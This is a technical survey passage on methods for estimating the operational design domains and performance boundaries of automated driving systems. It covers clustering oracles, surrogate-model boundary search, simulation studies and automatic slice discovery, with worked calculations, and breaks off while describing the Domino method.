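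In *Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features*, Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2024) proposed learning the cells as clusters and turning them into readable statements. They use a fuzzy behaviour oracle, a model that predicts from the driving conditions whether another model will behave reliably. "Fuzzy" means that a condition can belong to a cluster to a degree between 0 and 1. The oracle helps engineers write conditional ODD statements, such as one that excludes dark images only on city streets at night, and revise them after the vehicle is in use.

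In a case study of a lane-change assistant, Salvi and colleagues reported a 55% improvement in "scalability", by which they mean that the assistant could operate in a broader ODD. The figure measures the size of the domain, not how safely the assistant drives in it. A domain could grow because it now includes suitable conditions that were wrongly excluded before, or because it wrongly includes unsuitable ones, so the figure should be reported with an error rate.

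The same group gave more detail in a later study of a camera model. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, ran an object detector on labelled road images and recorded where it missed objects. Their attributes were the weather, type of scene and time of day from the image labels, and brightness, contrast, clearness and blur measured from the image itself. The program builds each cluster around a typical example p, and a condition o belongs to it to the degree

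μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

where σ is the cluster's width. A condition at distance σ from the example belongs to degree 0.5, and one at three times that distance to degree 0.1.

The program processes one image at a time. It predicts whether the detector will fail, then uses the true result to adjust the clusters, adding, merging or removing some as needed. It can therefore continue learning after deployment. But if engineers retrain the detector, the older results in each cluster come from a model the vehicle no longer uses.

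The program grouped 6,127 training images into ten clusters and classed the detector as reliable in eight. Salvi and colleagues turned these into a short specification in the format of the ISO 34503 standard. The specification includes city streets and highways at any time of day, in clear, snowy, overcast or partly cloudy weather. One conditional statement excludes clear nights on city streets when brightness, contrast and clearness are 18.167, 2.18 and 0.12.

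The specification is easy to read but harder to apply because, taken literally, it excludes only one exact combination of three decimal numbers. It doesn't define how far the excluded cluster extends, which a vehicle also needs. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that a single example may not represent its cluster well, and recommend larger datasets and additional safety mechanisms.

Calling the eight accepted clusters "reliable" is also generous, because hazardous misses occurred in about 23% of their frames. To relate this to safety, Salvi and colleagues assumed that the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres and that every miss leads to a crash. That gives 0.00051 crashes per frame, or about 18 an hour at ten frames per second. The second assumption is deliberately pessimistic, because a crash in their scenario takes 14 consecutive misses. If misses were independent, the probability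 of 14 in a row would be about one in a billion. But consecutive frames resemble one another, so the true crash rate probably lies between these extremes, and the range is too wide to show whether the domain is safe.

The clusters did not separate good conditions from bad ones very well either. Salvi and colleagues tested the oracle on new images from inside the domain. Their results imply that the detector missed an object in about 41% of these images, and that the oracle flagged only about 4% of the images where the detector missed something.

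### A lane-keeping system on Dutch roads

Researchers can count failures in datasets with thousands of images, but tests on public roads are usually much smaller. In *An Empirical Analysis to Assess the Operational Design Domain*, Farah, Bhusari and colleagues (2020) had 19 people each drive a Tesla Model S for 55 km in the Netherlands with Autosteer. Autosteer is a driver-assistance function, not an ADS, because the driver must supervise it. The researchers used the owner's manual to choose four situations: a tunnel and a curve inside the ODD, a city street without edge markings outside it, and a motorway off-ramp whose status the manual left unclear.

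With 19 drives, failure counts would have been of little use. If the car had never left its lane in a given situation, this would have shown with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 15%. Farah and colleagues instead calculated a risk from the car's position and motion. For each fixed object at the roadside, it is

R = ½ · k · M · V² · max(e^(−r/D), 0.001)

where M is the car's mass, V its speed towards the object, r the distance to the object, and D one-fourteenth of the lane width. The factor k expresses how rigid the object is, from 0.1 for a painted line to 0.7 for a concrete tunnel wall. The first part of the formula represents the energy of a crash and the last part its probability. They added the risks from all the objects and took the highest value in 15 seconds of driving.

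Average risk was highest on the unmarked street, followed by the tunnel, the off-ramp and the curve. Farah and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the curve and each of the other three, but reported none between the tunnel and the unmarked street, although the manual puts only one of them inside the ODD. The tunnel ranks high because the calculation counts a concrete wall seven times as much as a painted line at the same distance and speed, so the ranking depends partly on the values chosen for k. The calculation also leaves out other vehicles, which could change the result for the off-ramp in particular.

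Farah and colleagues could compare the four situations but could not decide which belong in the ODD, because that would require a maximum acceptable risk, which varies between manufacturers and is confidential. They also asked the drivers after each situation whether it was inside the ODD. About four-fifths of the answers for the off-ramp and 69% of those for the unmarked street disagreed with the manual, and most drivers thought both were inside. No driver classified all four situations correctly. If a system relies on a human supervisor, an accurate boundary is of limited use unless the supervisor knows where it is.

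### Choosing attributes and filling empty cells

| Approach | Who chooses the attributes | How the cells are cut | Cells with little data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk map (Lee and colleagues) | Engineers | Road segments crossed with levels of weather and light | Simulated or altered recordings fill the gaps |
| Uncertainty wrapper (Groß and colleagues; Gerber and colleagues) | Experts propose factors, and the tree selects among them | Splits on one attribute at a time, placed where error rates differ | Pruning merges small leaves, and the bound widens |
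| Fuzzy oracle (Salvi and colleagues) | Researchers, limited by the labels in the dataset | Clusters around typical examples | An allowance for sampling error |
| Road study (Farah and colleagues) | Researchers, guided by the owner's manual | Four situations chosen by hand | A risk formula replaces the failure count |

In every approach, people decide what to record. A tree can leave out a useless attribute, but it can't split on low sun if nobody recorded the sun's position. Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri (2024) rely even more on prior analysis. Their approach identifies unsafe areas of the operational domain and removes them, leaving a smaller space to test.

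Fixed cells make gaps in the data easy to see, but a map can have too many cells to test on real roads. With ten levels each for light, visibility and precipitation, a map of 1,000 road segments has a million cells. The risk map therefore needs simulated data, and its results in rare weather are only as good as the simulation.

A tree needs far fewer cells, but it can hide a rare condition by merging it with a common one. Suppose the vehicle fails in 2 of 20 cases with low sun and in none of 400 cases with the sun higher. If each leaf must contain at least 200 cases, the tree can't give the low-sun cases their own leaf. The merged leaf has 2 failures in 420 cases, a rate of about 0.5%, although the measured rate in low sun is 10%.

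Conditions missing entirely from the calibration data are even harder to notice, because a tree assigns every input to a leaf. If no calibration image shows snow, a snowy image still receives the bound of the leaf its other attributes lead to. The wrapper's check for use outside the intended scope is meant to prevent this, but Groß and colleagues left it out of their study because all their data were within scope.

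The fuzzy method has a different weakness with small cells. Salvi and colleagues calculate the sampling error as a multiple of √(γ(1 − γ)/n), where γ is the measured failure rate in a cluster of n cases. If there are no failures, both γ and the sampling error are zero. A cluster of three images without a miss would therefore look perfectly safe, whereas the wrapper's formula at 99.9% confidence would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 90%. Engineers could avoid this by using the wrapper's bound in the fuzzy method.

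A team can also get some evidence by testing small variations of the inputs it already has. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates a classifier's reliability by combining how often inputs occur in operation with tests of how the classifier responds to slightly altered inputs. The estimate is a single probability of error for a random input, so a team cannot use it to identify which conditions to exclude. Slightly altered daytime images also provide no evidence about performance at night, so a team still needs new tests for night driving. It can avoid many of these tests by concentrating on cells whose status is still in doubt.

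## Searching for the boundary with few tests

Suppose a team wants to test ten values of each of eight attributes, such as speed, rain, light and the distance to the car ahead. A full grid has 100 million combinations. At five minutes per simulation, running them all on one computer would take about 950 years. Most of the simulations would test conditions that are clearly easy or too hard, and the grid would still locate the performance boundary only to within one step of each attribute.

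The team can search more selectively with a surrogate model, a statistical model that takes little compute to run. They fit it to the results of the tests they have run and use it to predict the outcomes of the others. They then run the test that should reveal most about the boundary, refit the model and repeat. This is an example of level-set estimation, which means finding the inputs for which an unknown function lies above or below a threshold.

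### One round of the search

The team first needs a number to score each test. Suppose it records the smallest gap to the vehicle in front, which must be at least 1.5 metres. In this example, t is the limit on the gap rather than on the failure probability. If repeated runs of the same test always give the same gap, p(x) is either 0 or 1 at every point, and the performance boundary lies where the gap crosses t.

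The team spreads its first tests over the whole attribute space and fits a Gaussian process to the results. A Gaussian process treats the unknown gaps at any finite set of conditions as random variables that jointly follow a normal distribution. A kernel function sets how strongly the gaps at two conditions are correlated. A common choice is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the conditions and ℓ, the length scale, controls how quickly the correlation fades.

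Suppose that before testing, the model predicts a gap of 5 metres at every speed, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. One test at 50 km/h then gives a gap of 3 metres. With a length scale of 20 km/h, the correlation between 50 and 60 km/h is exp(−100/800) = 0.88. The predicted mean at 60 km/h becomes 5 + 0.88 × (3 − 5) = 3.2 metres, and the standard deviation falls to 2 × √(1 − 0.88²), or about 0.9 metres.

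With many tests, the same calculation uses matrices:

m(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y lists the measured gaps, and both y and m(x) are relative to the average expected at the start. K holds the covariances between the tested conditions, k(x) holds those between x and each tested condition, k(x, x) is the variance at x before testing, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. For a given kernel, the uncertainty s(x) depends on where the team has tested but not on the gaps it measured there.

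The team now has to choose the next test. A popular method is the straddle rule, which Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms*, trace to work by Bryan and colleagues in 2005. It picks the condition with the largest value of

1.96 s(x) − |m(x) − t|

The first term rewards uncertainty, and the second penalises distance from the limit. The table scores three candidates, with t = 1.5 metres.

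| Candidate | Predicted gap m(x) | Uncertainty s(x) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h in light rain | 1.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.196 − 0.1 = 0.096 |
| 50 km/h in heavy rain | 2.5 m | 0.8 m | 1.568 − 1.0 = 0.568 |
| 30 km/h in snow | 5.0 m | 1.2 m | 2.352 − 3.5 = −1.148 |

The light-rain candidate is closest to the limit, but the model's estimate of its gap is already uncertain by only about 20 centimetres. The snow candidate is the most uncertain, but its 95% interval, from 2.6 to 7.4 metres, lies entirely above the limit. The team therefore tests 50 km/h in heavy rain.

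Suppose the measured gap is 1.1 metres, a violation. The refit also changes the predictions for similar conditions. Say the model had predicted a gap of 2.8 metres for 45 km/h in heavy rain, with an uncertainty of 0.9 metres and a correlation of 0.8 with the tested condition. The new prediction is 2.8 + 0.8 × (0.9/0.8) × (1.1 − 2.5) = 1.54 metres, and the uncertainty falls to 0.9 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.54 metres. The score for this condition rises from 0.46 to 1.02, so it is a strong candidate for the next test. The team continues until its budget runs out or the estimated boundary stops moving.

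The candidate that the rule picks depends on the multiplier, which is 1.96 here. With a multiplier of 1, the rule would have picked the light-rain candidate, and with 10 it would have picked snow. Inatsu and colleagues show the same effect with 20 tests of a function that has two separate peaks above the threshold. With a multiplier of 1, all the tests were at points whose predictions were close to the threshold, while with 10 the tests were spaced almost evenly.

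Some related methods have a mathematical guarantee, but their multiplier grows with the number of tests. For the 100th test among 1,000 candidates, one such formula gives a multiplier of about 6.3. Inatsu and colleagues consider this too conservative in practice. They instead draw the square of the multiplier at random for each test, so the multiplier averages about 1.25. They prove that the expected classification loss still shrinks towards zero, assuming that the unknown function behaves like a random draw from the Gaussian process.

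### The boundary, the worst failure and the failure rate

*Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* (Winkelmann, Kohlhoff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three uses of surrogate models that call for different tests. Falsification means searching for a scenario in which the vehicle violates a requirement. Boundary identification means searching for the line between violation and success. Estimation means calculating how often violations occur, given how often each scenario occurs.

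Suppose the model predicts a gap of 0.2 metres at 90 km/h in heavy rain, with an uncertainty of 0.3 metres. A search for the worst failure would test this condition next, but the straddle rule gives it a score of −0.71 because the outcome is already nearly certain. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) describes a search for the worst failures, in which a Gaussian process predicts how critical a scenario is from parameters such as the speeds of the car and an obstacle. Such a search can help an engineer find a fault to repair, but finding many severe failures in one corner of the attribute space reveals little about where the failures stop.

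To estimate a failure rate, Winkelmann and colleagues weight the predicted chance of a violation by how often the scenario occurs. A boundary search does not account for this frequency, so the share of its tests that fail does not estimate the failure rate. The search selects tests close to the limit, and about half of them may fail even if the vehicle fails on one trip in 100,000. For the same reason, the upper bound that the uncertainty wrapper calculates from independent calibration cases does not apply to these tests.

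### Test counts and accuracy in simulated traffic

In *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019) simulated a car with a radar sensor approaching the end of a traffic jam in a left-hand bend. They varied the car's speed from 40 to 70 km/h, the speed of the last vehicle in the jam from 5 to 20 km/h, and the radar's opening angle from 10 to 25 degrees. Each run either ended in a collision or did not, so they used Gaussian process classification, which converts the model's output into a probability.

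The study compared purely random sampling with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each attribute's range into intervals so that the tests cover it evenly. Each method was used to create a set of 100 tests and a set of 1,000, with a tenth of each set held back to check the model's predictions. The model classified all ten held-back tests correctly in the small random set and nine of ten in the small Latin hypercube set. The misclassified test lay on the estimated boundary. Ten tests are too few to establish accuracy, since ten correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

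Comparing the boundaries is more informative. The two estimates from 100 tests were up to 4.5 units apart, and the two from 1,000 tests were up to 1.25 apart. These units combine km/h and degrees, but if the estimates differed only in the car's speed, the gaps would be 4.5 and 1.25 km/h. Batsch and colleagues chose all their tests in advance and left adaptive selection to future work, so these figures do not measure how many fewer tests an adaptive search would need. They also ignored sensor noise and treated the simulation as ground truth.

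The radar's opening angle is a property of the car, not of its surroundings, so an engineer deriving an operating domain for a particular car would fix the angle and keep the boundary between the two speeds.

Winkelmann and colleagues did select tests adaptively. They compared four surrogate models: a Gaussian process, a deep Gaussian process (several linked Gaussian processes), an ensemble of decision trees called extra-trees, and a Bayesian neural network, which also estimates its own uncertainty. The models predicted the outcomes of emergency braking (5 inputs), following another car (13), lane keeping (15) and parking (20). Each search ran in ten rounds, totaling 5,000 tests for emergency braking and 10,000 for each of the others. The researchers repeated every search 50 times.

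Winkelmann and colleagues' rule draws more tests where 1 − 2|P − 0.5| is higher, where P is the predicted probability of a critical outcome. It therefore favours conditions where success and failure are predicted to be equally likely. For the three candidates in the table above, the values are 0.32, 0.21 and 0.004, so this rule would favour the light-rain condition that the straddle rule did not choose. Winkelmann and colleagues suggest that accounting for uncertainty could improve their rule.

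The choice of tests affected accuracy more than the choice of model. For critical scenarios, the worst model with selected tests often predicted outcomes better than the best model with evenly spread tests. Critical scenarios were rare. In parking, a critical scenario was a crash at more than 10 km/h, and 10,000 evenly spread tests included only about ten.

With selected tests, three of the models could flag a group of scenarios that contained 90% of the critical ones and in which critical scenarios were at least about 100 times as common as in the whole space. If 10 scenarios in 10,000 are critical, the team would find nine of them by checking about 90 flagged scenarios. But finding the last one could require checking nearly all 10,000, because for that last one the models were sometimes no better than random selection. An operating domain that excluded only the flagged scenarios would wrongly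 include the critical ones the model had missed.

### Evolving scenarios and model behaviour together

*Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) varies the output of a learned model as well as the driving conditions. The tests ran Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator and required it to stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle in front. The search supplied the outputs of Pylot's obstacle detector: up to two detected objects, each with 11 parameters such as its type, position and time of appearance. Seven attributes of the scenario, such as weather and pedestrian density, brought the search to 29 dimensions.

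An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates and combines and randomly alters the best ones over many generations. Sharifi and colleagues keep one population of scenarios and another of detector outputs, because searching each is a smaller problem than searching their combinations. But whether an output is dangerous depends on the scenario. If the detector mistakes an animal for a pedestrian, the car may simply stop. The algorithm therefore runs each candidate with several partners from the other population and gives it the score of its best combination.

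The score measures closeness to a boundary where 10% of outcomes are unsafe, and lower scores are better. For each combination, the program counts the unsafe outcomes among similar combinations already simulated and calculates a confidence interval for their share. It then divides the distance between 10% and the further end of the interval by 90 percentage points. An interval from 5% to 15% gives 0.05/0.9 = 0.056. A combination with few tested neighbours has a wide interval and therefore a poor score.

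Sharifi and colleagues compared their method with random search and with a standard genetic algorithm, which evolves complete combinations in a single population. They ran each method ten times, with 1,300 simulations per run. The table gives the average number of boundary combinations that differ from one another by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Score must be below | Two populations | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
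|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 19.4 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 57.5 | 18.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.20 | 101.6 | 29.8 | 17.0 |

The two-population search found about three times as many combinations as the genetic algorithm at the looser limits, but none at the strictest limit in the table. No method found any with a score below 0.01, because such a score requires a 95% interval within roughly 0.9 percentage points of 10%. By a rough calculation, that takes more than 4,000 tests of similar combinations, three times the budget. The counts do not show how much of the boundary the search missed.

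Unlike a competence region, this boundary specifies which detector outputs would be dangerous in which scenarios, so it remains valid if engineers retrain the detector. But a given detector may never produce some of those outputs, so to calculate p(x) for an existing vehicle, a team would also have to measure how often the vehicle's detector produces each one under condition x.

### Decision trees and near-identical pairs

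A team can also use decision trees to choose tests. It fits a tree to the passed and failed runs, concentrates new tests in the leaves with many failures, and fits the tree again. Suppose 30 of 200 tests fail, and 25 of those failures fall in one leaf, which contains the 40 tests above 70 km/h in heavy rain. The team can run its next tests in that leaf and just outside it, to check whether the limit is really 70 km/h. The tree gives the team a rule that people can read, but if the team keeps testing in one failing leaf, it may never discover another.

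Winkelmann and colleagues' extra-trees model took about half a second to train on 10,000 tests, compared with about two minutes for the Gaussian process and half an hour for the neural network. Its predicted probabilities also matched the observed frequencies well. But the researchers note that, like decision trees, it has difficulty with interacting attributes.

Another approach is to find pairs of similar inputs with opposite outcomes. Sharifi and colleagues describe DeepJanus, a method by Riccio and Tonella that collects such pairs so that developers can draw a boundary between them. Narrowing a pair can take very few tests. If a car passes at 40 km/h and fails at 72 km/h, testing the midpoint each time reduces the gap from 32 to 1 km/h in five tests. But this locates the boundary for only one combination of the other attributes.

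Sharifi and colleagues object that if outcomes are partly random, a pair need not lie near the boundary, because even a reliable vehicle fails occasionally.

### Random outcomes in complete driving systems

In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) measured boundaries for seven driving systems in CARLA, varying one attribute at a time. In one scenario, two parked cars leave a corridor that ranges from 3.64 metres wide to completely closed. Each system drove through 12 versions of this scenario, three times each. They fitted a logistic curve to the share of runs without contact and defined the boundary as the width at which the curve crossed one half. For TFv6, a learned system with a camera, lidar and radar, the boundary was 2.84 metres, with a 95% interval from 2.59 to 3.14.

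They repeated runs because CARLA can give different results with identical settings. Five such runs produced two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics simulation diverged. If a surrogate is built on the assumption that results are repeatable, such a difference would appear as a real feature of the boundary.

A 50% boundary is also far from the limit a passenger would want. If the success rate follows the logistic curve, with 50% at 2.84 metres and 90% at 3.04 metres, it reaches 99.9% only at about 3.47 metres. This figure depends on the shape of the curve, which three runs at each width cannot verify, because three successes out of three are compatible with a failure probability of up to 63%.

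The boundary also moved when the obstacles changed. SimLingo, a system built on a vision-language model, needed 3.38 metres between the parked cars but 2.44 metres between street barriers and a vending machine. HiP-AD, which uses six cameras, needed 2.51 metres between the cars and 2.85 metres between the other objects. A domain that specifies only a minimum width would therefore be wrong for one of the two scenes.

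More difficult conditions did not always produce worse results. When a vending machine and two bins stood at different depths, from outside the lane to inside it, TFv6 would not pass in 20 of 36 runs, starting with the shallowest positions, where the lane was clear. It passed cleanly in every run only at the deepest position. A search that tests midpoints works only if the result changes once as depth increases, so its answer here would have been meaningless.

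Crashes near a boundary can also have different causes. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated traffic to create situations in which the driving system crashes even though a crash is physically avoidable. A car at 20 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so braking alone cannot prevent a crash with a stationary obstacle that appears 20 metres ahead, although steering might. Ruan and colleagues calculate a score from such limits and direct the search towards situations where a crash is avoidable. Training driving systems on the resulting scenarios reduced their crash rates. Separating avoidable from unavoidable crashes helps an engineer repair a system, but an engineer drawing a domain still has to count the unavoidable ones, because p(x) includes every violation under condition x.

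*Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026) describes a search based on records from a real electric car running Apollo, an open-source driving system, at low speed. The safety margin is the distance to an object minus the safe distance at the current speeds. The search rewards plausible situations near the edge of this margin and penalises unsafe ones. Engineers can then reconstruct comparable situations in simulation.

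### Sudden jumps, many attributes and separate failure regions

A Gaussian process usually assumes that the output changes smoothly, but driving decisions can change it abruptly. For example, a car turning left might either wait, leaving a gap of 10 metres to oncoming traffic, or go, leaving half a metre. No condition produces a gap of 1.5 metres, although there is a clear boundary between waiting and going. The Gaussian process fits a gradual slope between the two outcomes and can put the boundary in the wrong place.

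*Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) demonstrates this outside driving. It measures accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect boundary. In one problem, a ball rolls into one of two hollows, depending on three parameters. The straddle rule never reached an F1 score of 0.97 within 250 simulations. In a model of a genetic switch with four parameters, the Gaussian process methods never reached 0.95 from any starting set. Methods that learned only which side of the boundary each test fell on did better in both problems.

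The best of these methods moves along the current estimate of the boundary and spreads new tests over it. Betti and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss a second, separate failure region. The initial tests therefore matter a great deal. If such a region fills 0.1% of the attribute space, 100 random tests have a 90% chance of missing it, and 1,000 still have a 37% chance.

*Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) places more emphasis on covering the space. Ge and colleagues treat each test as representing a small sphere of similar scenarios and push the spheres apart to reduce overlap, until they cover a chosen share of the space. This can reveal separate regions, provided that scenarios within a sphere have the same outcome. They consider it difficult to cover the space and find critical scenarios quickly at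 the same time.

Each added attribute makes the space harder to cover with tests. With 20 attributes, a box that spans 80% of every attribute's range contains only 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, of the space. Most conditions are then far from any test. The computation required by a standard Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of tests, so doubling the tests multiplies it by eight.

Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions*, reduce this difficulty by fitting separate Gaussian processes in several small regions. Each region moves towards the predicted boundary. It grows if the predicted values inside it fall on both sides of the threshold, and shrinks otherwise. When a region becomes too small, the program starts another where a global model's prediction of the boundary is most uncertain.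 Ngo and colleagues report that the method needed fewer tests than existing methods on problems with 2 to 1,000 dimensions.

The number of attributes alone does not determine how many tests a team needs, as the budgets in the driving studies suggest.

| Study | Attributes varied | Simulations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulat and colleagues, parked cars | 1 | 36 per driving system | 50% boundary for TFv6 between 2.59 and 3.14 m |
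| Batsch and colleagues | 3 | 100 or 1,000 | Two estimates up to 4.5 or 1.25 units apart |
| Winkelmann and colleagues | 5 to 20 | 5,000 or 10,000 | Most critical scenarios found, but not always all |
| Sharifi and colleagues | 29, including detector outputs | 1,300 per run | 57.5 distinct combinations with a score below 0.10 |

Winkelmann and colleagues found that accuracy seemed to depend more on how complicated the system's behaviour was than on the number of inputs. They advise against removing inputs just to make the model smaller, since an omitted input may be crucial.

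### A surrogate that is confident and wrong

The search relies on the model's estimate of its uncertainty, which may be too low. In the example with one test at 50 km/h, a length scale of 20 km/h gave an uncertainty of about 0.9 metres at 60 km/h. With a length scale of 5 km/h, it would have been almost 2 metres. If the gap changes quickly enough to need the shorter scale but the model uses the longer one, the search may skip a condition in which the vehicle fails.

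A single length scale may also fit one part of the space and not another. Winkelmann and colleagues give the example of a car that cuts in ahead of the automated vehicle. Reducing the time gap from 10 seconds to 8 makes little difference, but reducing it from 3 seconds to 1 matters a great deal. A model trained mainly on large gaps will be too confident about small ones.

The more flexible neural network had a different problem. In some lane-keeping scenarios, the controller became unstable and the car strayed far from its path, but the network treated these rare events as noise. Winkelmann and colleagues suggest using flexible models early in development, when tests take few resources, and more reliable ones such as Gaussian processes to support approval. They also advise treating any surrogate's risk predictions with caution.

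A team can check the estimated region by running new tests drawn at random from the driving conditions inside it. To show with 95% confidence that the average failure probability there is at most 0.001, the team needs about 3,000 independent tests without a failure, more than twice as many tests as Sharifi and colleagues allowed. At five minutes each, these tests would take one computer about ten days. If a test fails and the team redraws the boundary to exclude that failure, it needs a new set of random tests for the new region.

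## Finding pockets of poor performance inside the region

A region can pass random tests and still contain a slice, a subset of cases that share some property, in which the model often fails. Automatic methods look for groups that have both a high error rate and a property people can recognise, because simply grouping all the failures together would give a 100% error rate without showing an engineer which conditions to avoid.

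### Searching combinations of labelled attributes

Suppose a team tests a pedestrian detector on 10,000 labelled cases and accepts a miss rate of up to 5% in each condition. The table lists the detector's misses.

| | Dry | Rain | All weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 70 of 7,000 (1.0%) | 20 of 1,400 (1.4%) | 90 of 8,400 (1.1%) |
| Dusk | 20 of 1,400 (1.4%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 60 of 1,600 (3.75%) |
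| All light | 90 of 8,400 (1.1%) | 60 of 1,600 (3.75%) | 150 of 10,000 (1.5%) |

A detector can perform acceptably in rain overall and at dusk overall, but miss one pedestrian in five when it rains at dusk. A team that checks one attribute at a time would include this combination in the domain.

The program Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) describe in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, searches such combinations level by level: single attribute values, then pairs, then triples. It compares each slice with the rest of the data using the effect size

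φ = √2 · (e₁ − e₂) / √(v₁ + v₂)

where e₁ and e₂ are the average losses in the slice and in the rest (here, the miss rates), and v₁ and v₂ are the variances. In the example, φ is 0.18 for rain, 0.18 for dusk and 0.65 for the two together. With a threshold of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in some experiments, only the combination counts as a problem.

Slice Finder also requires the difference to be statistically significant. Rain alone would pass that test because 1,600 cases are enough to show that its slightly higher miss rate is real. The effect size distinguishes small real differences from large ones.

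The program does not search inside a slice it has already reported. With a threshold of 0.15, it would report rain and dusk separately and never test the combination. A team that excluded both slices would give up 30% of the cases instead of 2%, so a team defining a domain should also search inside the reported slices.

With 32 attributes of two values each, there are 41,728 slices of up to three attributes. A program can skip the combinations inside a slice that is too small, because adding a condition never makes a slice larger. It can't skip them just because the slice has a low error rate, as the example shows. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) discards every slice with fewer than ten cases, along with everything inside it. With four attributes per slice, its search ran about 510 times faster than one that tried every combination.

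Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, also use limits on the errors a slice can contain. For example, a slice with three failures cannot contain a group of 100 cases with an error rate above 3%. SliceLine ranks slices by

α · (e₁ − e)/e − (1 − α) · (N − n)/n

where e is the overall error rate, N the number of cases, n the size of the slice and α usually 0.95. Rain at dusk scores 9.3 and rain alone 1.2. If the data contained only 20 cases of rain at dusk, with the same miss rate, the score would be −13. This ranking suits an engineer who wants to remove as many errors as possible, but a pointwise limit applies to rare conditions too. Subgroup discovery, a branch of data mining, addresses a similar problem, as Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*.

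### Correcting for the number of combinations

The more slices a program tests, the more of them look bad by chance. Chung and colleagues calculate that eight tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Nine two-valued attributes give 162 slices of one or two attributes. If all 162 were harmless, about eight would still fail on average.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, leaving 0.03% for each of the 162. Slice Finder instead uses α-investing, which starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses some of it on each test and adds to it after each discovery. Engineers don't have to fix the number of tests in advance, and the expected number of false discoveries stays below a chosen share of the expected total number of discoveries.

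Both corrections make real slices harder to find. Suppose the team had only ten cases of rain at dusk, with two misses. At the overall miss rate of 1.5%, two or more misses in ten cases would occur by chance 0.9% of the time. That result is significant in an uncorrected test but not after the Bonferroni correction. In ordinary debugging, the stricter test keeps engineers from investigating chance results. But when the team is defining an operating domain, an undetected slice is a false inclusion, so the team should treat these ten cases as a reason to run more tests in rain at dusk.

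### When a vision-language model supplies the labels

Few driving images come with detailed labels, so Gannamaneni and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to label pedestrians by attributes such as age and clothing colour. They then ran SliceLine on the labels.

Wrong labels hide weak slices by mixing them with other cases. Let a be the error rate among images that received a label and b the rate among those that did not. Let q be the share of labelled images that really have the attribute, and r the share of unlabelled images that really lack it. The corrected error rate is

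(a · r − b · (1 − q)) / (q + r − 1)

If a is 10%, b is 2%, q is 0.6 and r is 0.95, the true error rate for the attribute is 15.8%. The formula assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the tested model's errors, but an image too dark for the detector may also be too dark for CLIP.

Gannamaneni and colleagues checked the method on photographs of celebrities with known attributes, using a classifier that should have recognised each image as a person. For women in hats, the observed error rate was 38%, the corrected rate 61% and the true rate 69%. For beardless people in hats, the corrected rate was too high, at 69% compared with a true rate of 51%.

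They then tested a pedestrian detector on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. Its worst slice, occluded pedestrians in crops labelled "not blurry", had a corrected error rate of 22.1%, against about 5.7% overall. All five of the worst slices included the label "not blurry", which would be surprising if the label were accurate, since blur should make detection harder. A manual check of 60 images suggested the label was right only 48% of the time. At that accuracy, the denominator of the correction is about 0.19, and an error of one percentage point in the observed rate shifts the corrected rate by 3.7 points. The occlusion labels came with the dataset, so the occlusion part of the finding is more credible.

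On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, a segmentation model had a corrected error rate of 10.5% for adults labelled as having dark skin and about 1.5% for all pedestrians. The five worst slices all included the dark-skin label, which was right in about 55% of checked images. The gap is large enough to justify repeating the measurement with human labels.

### Domino, step by step

A search over attributes can't find a weakness that involves an attribute nobody listed. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) instead groups the images first and describes the groups afterwards.

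Domino uses CLIP to turn each image into a vector, so that images with similar content usually have vectors close together. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the images as coming from several overlapping groups. For each image i, the model uses the vector zᵢ, the true label yᵢ and the tested classifier's prediction ŷᵢ. It looks for the groups that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · N(zᵢ; μⱼ, Cⱼ) · [P(yᵢ | j) · P(ŷᵢ | j)]^γ

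Here P(j) is the share of images in group j, and N is a normal density with centre μⱼ and covariance Cⱼ. The exponent γ determines how much labels and predictions count relative to visual similarity.

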